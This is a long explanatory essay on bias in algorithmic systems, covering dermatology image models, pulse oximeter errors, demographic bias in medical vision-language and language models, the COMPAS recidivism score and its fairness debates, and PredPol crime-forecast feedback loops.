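Having too few examples of a group is a more likely cause of errors in dermatology, where the large public image collections mostly show light skin. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy results. They matched lesions on dark skin to lesions on light skin by diagnosis and by the patient's age and sex, then tested how well three models distinguished cancers from harmless lesions. ModelDerm was available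 online, and the other two were research models. The table gives the models' AUCs before and after further training (fine-tuning) on the new photographs.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | not possible | not possible |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

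DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it caught about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and about 11 of the 48 on dark skin. Applying fairness training methods to the old data did not narrow this gap, but training on the new photographs closed it. The researchers measured that improvement on their own collection, so it may be smaller at a clinic with other cameras and patients.

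Labels can also be biased. Three dermatologists who judged the same lesions from the photographs alone caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Many earlier datasets took their labels from judgements like these, so adding more pictures of dark skin labelled this way would introduce label bias.

Researchers dispute how much of the problem is due to skin colour, because clinics that treat more dark-skinned patients may also see different diseases. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two. The balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy in each category) of a model trained on skin cancers fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on a collection dominated by other complaints, such as eczema and infections. On the Stanford photographs, the same model's scores differed by only 0.14 between skin-tone groups,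 and it did worst on the lightest skin. The team also cites a study of a proprietary teledermatology system, which found that errors were more closely related to the type of condition than to patients' demographics.

This is good evidence that unfamiliar diseases affect performance, but weaker evidence that skin tone does not. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the 0.14 gap is not directly comparable with the fall to 0.21, because the first comes from a choice between two answers and the second from a choice among seven. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, estimated that AUC was 0.07 lower on average for darker skin. The measure of skin tone is also unreliable. Most of these studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how it reacts to sunlight and, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based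 Diagnostic Models* points out, was never meant as a general scale of skin colour.

### An oxygen meter that reads too high

Sometimes the instrument that produced the data is at fault. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that the finger absorbs. Hospitals use it routinely, and its readings go into the records that people use to build AI systems. Comparisons with blood drawn from an artery show that it tends to read too high. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports an average overestimate of 2.60 percentage points for Black patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 1.58 for white patients.

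Suppose a warning system alerts nurses when a reading drops below 91%, and two patients both have a true level of 89%. With those average errors, the white patient's oximeter would show 90.6% and set off the alert, but the Black patient's would show 91.6%, so the system would not alert the nurses.

Oximeter readings can also serve as labels. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model trained to estimate blood oxygen from a person's breathing, with oximeter readings as the correct answers. Those readings were higher on average for Black subjects. The model's estimates differed less between Black and white subjects, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model reduced the bias. That is plausible, but confirming it would require arterial blood samples. A model that predicted everyone's true oxygen level would appear to make larger errors for Black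 patients if it were evaluated against oximeter labels.

Subtracting an extra point from every Black patient's reading would not solve this. The racial difference grew as readings fell, so a fixed correction would be least adequate for the sickest patients. Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour.

Researchers have looked for harm to patients from pulse oximeter errors, which the X-ray and skin studies did not do. Hidden, or occult, hypoxemia is a dangerously low oxygen level despite a normal oximeter reading. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that an influential study by Sjoding and colleagues found it almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and that a study of intensive care patients found it in 6.2% of Black and 3.6% of white patients. In five databases covering 87,971 patients, *Analysis of Discrepancies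 Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* linked hidden hypoxemia to higher mortality and later organ dysfunction. Other researchers have linked the errors to delays in giving oxygen and in treating COVID-19, according to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*.

This evidence does not show how many deaths the faulty readings caused. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, judged the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about unequal clinical harm. There were few studies, and they generally measured how common hidden hypoxemia was separately from how those patients fared. The unequal readings are well established, and unequal harm is likely, but studies have not measured that harm well.

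In January 2025 the FDA proposed new recommendations for testing oximeters, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), would not bind manufacturers. Even if devices improve, years of old readings will remain in hospital databases, where developers will keep using them.

### Models that learn from reports and text

The X-ray models of 2021 needed a label for every disease. Newer vision-language models learn from images paired with the radiologist's written report, and can then look for a condition that a user names in words. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a research model of this kind trained on the Boston X-rays. Its training used no disease labels, which gave some hope that it would pick up less human bias.

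On 666 Stanford images, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The racial comparison includes few Black patients. They account for about 5% of the full Stanford collection, which would mean around 36 of the 666 images. A much larger test used 39,053 images from Spain and 48 findings that the model could detect reasonably well. The gap between men and women exceeded five percentage points for 31 of the findings, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of them.

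Dropping the labels helped on Boston test images, where CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model of similar accuracy, but the conventional model generally did better at outside hospitals. The researchers also tried naming the patient's group in the question, for example by asking about "this female patient". Gaps shrank for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

Researchers can test general-purpose language models more directly, by changing a patient's described identity and keeping every clinical detail the same. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models this way on 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the models occasionally changed their advice depending on the patient's background. They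 suggested CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

Many of the differences were recommendations for more intervention. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and that they recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. Unneeded procedures and psychiatric referrals can also hurt patients, so counting only missed care would overlook part of the problem. Real differences in disease are a weaker explanation here than for the X-ray results, because the symptoms were identical and the researchers found no support in clinical reasoning or guidelines for the different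 recommendations. These were test cases, so no patient received the advice.

The direction of the bias varies from model to model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports an audit of three Chinese models. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of the practice cases it wrote for medical students.

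The way a model is prompted may also affect its bias. A 2026 study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 diagnostic puzzles, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Plain questions produced ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, and in four of them the models were less accurate for Black patients. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, they found no significant differences. This is encouraging, but differences too small for the test to detect could remain, and puzzles set for radiologists are unlike the incomplete notes of a busy emergency department. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models doing emergency triage handled missing information better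 than conventional machine learning did. Hospitals may well adopt them for that reason before anyone has measured how their biases affect patients.

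## Defendants: the COMPAS risk score

American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants wait for trial in jail and, in some states, what sentences they receive. The best known is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, and much of the research on algorithmic fairness since then has examined how both can be true.

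### What goes into the score

A COMPAS report assesses a person's needs, such as housing, work and drug treatment, and rates the risk of recidivism, or committing another crime. The risk scales run from 1 to 10, and one covers violent crime alone. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The information comes from the defendant's criminal file and from an interview or questionnaire. In Broward County, Florida, which uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, most defendants fill in the questionnaire when they arrive at the jail.

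Race is not an input to the COMPAS score, but outsiders do not know exactly which inputs it uses. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* described scores derived from 137 questions and reported that the formula included education and whether the defendant had a job. When academic researchers later wrote of 137 inputs, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* put the number at six and said that most of the questions served only the needs assessment. Nobody outside the company can check this, because equivant keeps the calculation secret.

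### A sentence in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy in court. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The report included a warning that courts should not use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The scores were meant to identify people who would benefit from treatment and problems that supervision should address.

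The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, telling Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as being at "high risk to the community." The judge also cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. Loomis received six years in prison and five more under supervision.

Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process because he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, the score was based on the behaviour of a group, and it took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

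In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS as long as the score does not determine the outcome and they observe certain cautions. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported that the justices acknowledged concerns about how the tool's risk factors correlate with race and noted that Wisconsin had not tested it on the state's own population. The ruling gives defendants little protection, because a judge can nearly always say that other factors supported the sentence, and a defendant has no way to show that the score was decisive.

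### Counting the errors in Broward County

ProPublica chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, then looked for a new arrest and charge within two years. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. To compare error rates, they used 7,214 people and treated a medium or high score as a flag.

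| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrests among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

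ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row, which shows that flagged defendants were arrested again at about the same rate in both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp checked the individual scores and found them calibrated for each race.

Some critics thought it unfair to count a medium score as a flag. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, so the ratio between them grew.

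The same data bear on Loomis's complaint about sex. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward did not use. Taking sex into account can make a score more accurate for women, but this would not have helped Loomis, who is a man.

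### Why both sides had their numbers right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal error rates followed from the equal predictive value that Northpointe was defending. The proof needs only arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with a base rate *p*, so that *Np* of them reoffend. If the false negative rate is FNR, the score correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For each correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

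FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group, 50% reoffend. The score flags 390 of the 600 reoffenders and 260 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, 30% reoffend. The score flags 234 of the 360 reoffenders and 156 of the 840 others, a false positive rate of 19%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. The false positive rate is lower in the second group because fewer people are wrongly flagged and more people don't reoffend.

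With base rates of 51% and 39%, COMPAS could not have had equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Chouldechova estimates that giving Black defendants the same PPV and the same lower false positive rate as white defendants would have raised their false negative rate to around 70%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each race, because even a small difference in PPV allows much more equal error rates.

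Unequal base rates may not be the whole explanation. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Since COMPAS does not use race, the remaining gap presumably came from its other inputs, or from details of people's records that a count of priors leaves out.

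Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a threshold. Their three conditions are that a score is calibrated within each group, that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. No score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

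The reason is that the scores in a calibrated group must average out to its base rate. If *x* is the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average of those who do, then:

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, so *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or *p* is nearly the same in both groups. The theorem applies to any way of producing risk estimates, including a judge's own assessment.

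No mathematical proof can show which condition should be given up. There is a strong practical argument for calibration. If a score of 7 meant a lower risk in one racial group than in another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the score differently by race. But calibration guarantees little on its own. A score that assigned every Black defendant in Broward a risk of 51% and every white defendant 39%, ignoring everything else about them, would be calibrated.

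Equal error rates are also appealing, because people who are not going to reoffend should run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes two replies. Sam Corbett-Davies and others argue that more Black defendants have high scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which help to predict reoffending. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson accepts that there are plenty of reasons to be troubled by the unequal rates, but argues that the same objection applies to any practice of restricting liberty because of predicted risk, with or without a formula.

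Stevenson's point seems right, and it means that how the score is used matters more than which measure is chosen. If a high score leads to drug treatment or job training, a wrongly flagged person may benefit. If every flag added ten months in jail, Broward's false positive rates would add about two more months, on average, for Black defendants with no new arrest than for white defendants with no new arrest.

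### An arrest is not the same as a crime

In all these figures, a new arrest counts as a new crime. But police fail to identify many offenders. They cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites. Some of the people ProPublica counted as wrongly flagged had probably reoffended without getting caught. Some of those it counted as reoffending may have been arrested for something they did not do.

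This matters most if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%. If the same arrest rates apply to people with a 40% chance of a new arrest, their true chance of reoffending is 50% in group A and 80% in group B. A score calibrated to arrests would be the same for all of them, just as the hospital score was the same for patients with equal costs but unequal illness.

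Northpointe's defence would then be much weaker, because calibration to arrests would hide bias in predicting crime. ProPublica's error rates would be wrong too. Among people with no new arrest, group B has more undetected reoffenders. A useful score flags many of them, and they are counted as false positives, so the measured false positive rate would be inflated more in group B than in group A. The real gap between the groups would probably be wider than the measured one. The impossibility results would also be less of an obstacle, because with equal true rates of reoffending, a score could in principle be fair by every measure discussed here. But nobody has the records needed to build or check such a score.

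In Broward, the gap between 51% and 39% would disappear if police were about 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one. A ratio that large is plausible for drug crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. They also cite estimates that Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, although police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often. A meta-analysis they cite found that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

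Their evidence on violent crime is weaker. They argue that Black people do not commit more of it once researchers adjust for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. But Chouldechova's formula uses the raw base rate, without those adjustments. If poverty leads to more offending and Black defendants are more likely to be poor, the raw rates will differ even if the police treat everyone alike. They also make an unreliable comparison between the racial make-up of arrests for violent crime in 2015 and that of convictions in 2006.

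One response is to predict only violent crime, where the police have less choice about whom to pursue. But violent crime is much harder to predict. Only 20% of the people whom COMPAS flagged for violence were arrested for a violent crime in the next two years. The false positive rates were still 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

Another response is to leave out inputs that mostly reflect policing, much as leaving out some features could improve the hospital models. Including a defendant's neighbourhood, for example, can make a score better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime if police patrol some areas more heavily than others. Arrest records cause a similar problem when police use them to predict where crimes will happen.

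### A mistake in the data, and a test against laypeople

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an error in the file that many researchers had used to test fairness methods. ProPublica collected arrests up to 1 April 2016, so it had less than two years of records for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. The reporters dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This left 998 people in the file who should not have been there. Removing them lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

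The error does not undermine ProPublica's main charge against COMPAS, because the false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The correction hardly changes the false negative rate but lowers the PPV, so a flag was a less reliable sign of a future arrest than either side had thought. The reporters had themselves disclosed a smaller problem. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% matched a person's score to the wrong criminal record.

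In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the Broward data to examine whether COMPAS was worth using. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, they reported that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

In response, equivant suggested that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-question formula on the same people, which can make a model look better than it is. That is a reasonable worry about complicated models, but a formula with two inputs and thousands of records can hardly be fitted to individual cases. The company also said the result favoured COMPAS, arguing that the tool had reached the accepted standard for risk tools, an AUC of 0.70. ProPublica measured how well COMPAS ranked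 defendants in Broward, using a statistic closely related to AUC, and got values between 0.64 and 0.66.

Barenstein's correction makes COMPAS's 65% accuracy look worse. If only 36.2% of defendants had a new arrest, predicting that nobody would be rearrested would be right 63.8% of the time. That prediction would be useless for deciding whom to detain, and COMPAS does rank people better than chance, but 65% accuracy is still poor for a tool that can affect whether someone goes to jail.

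### Does a fairer score cost accuracy?

Many researchers argue that forcing a risk score to treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy at predicting arrests is the wrong thing to protect. If arrests are biased, a model that predicts them less well may predict crime just as well or better. The argument is sound, and the same reasoning led Obermeyer's team to replace the cost label in the hospital score. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's statistics support the argument much less than their article suggests.

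The paper's main empirical claim is that being Black raises a defendant's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. The researchers used three methods designed to imitate an experiment by comparing Black defendants with others who are otherwise alike. Such methods work only if the data include everything that affects the score and differs between the groups. According to the text, the comparison controlled for criminal history, but the appendix lists no measure of prior arrests or convictions. It lists sex, year of birth, marital status, legal and custody status, and some administrative details. Differences in criminal records may therefore account for part, or even most, of the estimated effect of race. The appendix also lists a supervision level that appears to be COMPAS's own recommendation. If so, the comparison partly controlled for the score it was meant to explain.

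A second claim is that algorithms like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. The article treats ProPublica's file as that training data, but the file contains scores that COMPAS had already produced for people in Broward. The researchers trained a new model to imitate those scores, and its predictions were more unequal. One group received the favourable result 48% as often as the other in the original scores, and 38% as often in the new model's predictions. This doesn't show whether COMPAS itself was more biased than the data its makers used.

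Such an imitation can exaggerate differences. If 60% of people with certain characteristics have high scores, a model that must label each person high risk or not will make the fewest mistakes by labeling them all high risk.

The article also tests a fairer model, which the researchers adjusted until it gave Black and non-Black defendants favourable predictions at nearly equal rates. It did this by classifying almost everyone as low risk: 607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others. A court could reasonably decide to do the same, but it would not need an algorithm. When the researchers checked the predictions against new arrests, the adjusted model had flagged 12 of the 262 Black defendants who were arrested again, compared with 155 for the unadjusted model. The article is hard to follow here because it changes which result it calls positive.

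Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that an adjustment could correct too much or too little. Getting it right would require knowing how biased arrests are for each kind of crime, and the evidence is not that precise. Their broader conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests does not prove whether public safety has suffered.

### What judges do with the scores

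ProPublica measured defendants' scores but not judges' decisions. The 805 Black defendants who were flagged but not arrested again were not necessarily jailed because of the flag, since judges could have ignored the score or reached the same decision without it. Evidence about how judges respond to risk scores comes from other states and other tools.

Kentucky's HB 463 made risk assessment mandatory in pretrial decisions. Supporters of risk scores generally hope courts can release more people without an increase in crime. In a study by Stevenson that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, more defendants missed court dates and more committed crimes before trial after the law passed. Rural defendants had been about eight percentage points more likely to stay in jail than urban and suburban ones. That gap closed and then reversed, partly because rural judges responded more to the law. But the release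 rate outside rural areas also fell, from about 70% in January 2010 to 55% in January 2016.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the regional differences to the choice of what the score predicts. Differences between judges seem a more likely explanation, since all the judges worked under the same law. The law may not have caused the whole fall, because a comparison over six years also includes the effects of anything else that changed in Kentucky's courts.

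Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges changed their sentences when the state introduced the scores but relied on them less over time, and the researchers found no detectable reduction in crime. They estimated that if judges had followed the scores strictly, far fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones.

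The judges' treatment of young people shows why they departed from the scores. Youth is a strong sign of risk, and in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged ones with similar records. But many people also think the young are less to blame for what they do, and a score that predicts only reoffending doesn't indicate how much weight a judge should give to blame. Virginia's judges gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older defendants with the same risk level.

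Judges in Virginia, who had discretion in sentencing, gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The gap remained after Stevenson and Doleac accounted for the sentence recommended by state guidelines and for which judge heard the case.

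## Residents: crime forecasts built on police records

Police departments also use records of past crimes to forecast where new ones will happen, and send patrols there. Unlike a COMPAS score, which applies to one defendant, a forecast for a street affects everyone who lives on it, including people the police have never arrested. PredPol, short for "predictive policing", was one of the first and most widely used forecasting programs. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed it and released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), a nonprofit newsroom. The company that sold it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed two years later.

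### How PredPol chose where to send patrols

PredPol divided a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block. It used the type, place and time of each past crime and no data on race or on individuals. The model came from research on earthquakes. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, the model assumes that a crime makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The expected number of crimes per day in a box at time *t* is:

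*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the box's usual rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime, at time *tᵢ*. Each crime sets off an average of *θ* further crimes, and *ω* controls how quickly the effect fades. If *μ* is 0.01, *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1, a burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which triples the box's rate to 0.03. After a week, about half the increase has faded and the rate is about 0.02.

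The software then listed the boxes with the highest rates. In Plainfield, New Jersey, it made 80 predictions a day, each with an address, a type of crime and a police shift of just under 12 hours, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Officers were supposed to visit the boxes and deter crime by being there.

Seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but police records include only the crimes that someone reports or an officer finds. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses this difference to explain why a model that works for earthquakes can reinforce bias in policing.

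### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied the problem with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which district the only officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

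Suppose the districts have equal crime, every patrol finds one crime, and the old records happen to contain three crimes in A and two in B. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Officer patrols | Records in A | Records in B | Chance of patrolling A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | B | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| 4 | A | 6 | 3 | 67% |
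| 5 | A | 7 | 3 | 70% |

District A now has more than twice as many records as B. With different draws, B could have taken the lead, but each new record changes the split less as records accumulate, so an early lead tends to last. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting counts. If A starts with three records and B with two, A's share has about a 15% chance of settling between 45% and 55%, and about an 18% chance of settling above 80%. The department cannot discover the mistake from its own records, because they match its patrols.

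If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the one with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, patrols find a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. A department that started with an even split and then divided each month's patrols according to the previous month's records would send B 52% of its patrols in the second month, because B produced 11 of every 21 records in the first. Those patrols would raise B's share of the records to 55%, and after two years B would be getting 91% of the patrols. In the urn model, older records slow this process but do not stop it. The researchers' goal was to patrol in proportion to crime, which would keep B's share at 52%.

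Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find, and a larger share where patrols are more frequent. If 70% of patrols go to A and the rest to B, the department drops each crime found in A with a probability of 70%, and each crime found in B with a probability of 30%. Suppose one patrol in five finds a crime. Out of 1,000 patrols, the 700 in A find 140 crimes and the 300 in B find 60, and the department keeps 42 from each area.

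This works for any split. If *p* is the share of patrols that go to A, the rates of new records are:

A: *p* × *λ*_A × (1 − *p*)  B: (1 − *p*) × *λ*_B × *p*

Both contain *p*(1 − *p*), so their ratio is the ratio of the crime rates. A department could apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data. In simulations, the correction brought PredPol's forecasts close to the right split, though they still varied a lot. But the method assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers search people more readily in one district, the corrected records will still be biased.

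### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on the police, they applied results from a national health survey to a simulated population with the same make-up as Oakland's. By this estimate, drug use was about equally common across the city. But drug arrests were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely poor and non-white areas, as in the rest of the city.

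Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly the same for both groups. The old records were already skewed enough to produce this result without a feedback loop. In a second test, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere.

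National survey results may not fit Oakland, and they locate drug users at home, whereas police record where they catch people. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply to critics, points out that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop appears whenever patrols find extra crime, even if the survey estimates are wrong. That is correct, but the 20% was an assumption, and the study observed no real patrols.

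### Crimes that victims report

Drug possession is close to a worst case for feedback between patrols and crime records, because it rarely has a victim who calls the police. PredPol's founders argued that most forecasting systems use crimes like burglary and robbery, which the public reports whether or not a patrol is nearby. Any feedback would then send officers to the places where people are asking for help.

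The urn model partly supports them. For the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, the right split of patrols was 57% to 43%. When the model used only crimes that patrols found, it eventually sent every patrol to one district. When victims' reports have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives that district about 60%, a much smaller error.

That calculation assumes that victims in both districts are equally likely to call the police. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a federal report which found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and better-off ones. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 40 in the other, a forecast based on those reports will predict more burglaries in the first, even without a feedback loop.

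The direction of the bias also depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, using all types of recorded crime. Both PredPol and conventional hot-spot maps created feedback loops, but patrols mostly became concentrated in white neighbourhoods. PredPol amplified bias faster, yet on average it was fairer and more accurate than the maps.

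*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines what happened when real officers followed the forecasts. The data came from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers in each division received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. It was decided at random whether PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

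| Division | Black share of arrests, analyst days | Black share of arrests, algorithm days | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 102 | 208 |

Each group's share of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people in a division barely differed between algorithm days and the other days. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on algorithm days, but reported crime there was also higher. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill.

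This is useful evidence that switching from an analyst to the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal across a division. But about 94% of the arrests on algorithm days were outside the boxes, so the division-wide shares could hardly have changed. Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests rose from 49% with the analysts to 56% with the algorithm. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 169 arrests in the analysts' boxes and 326 in the algorithm's, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

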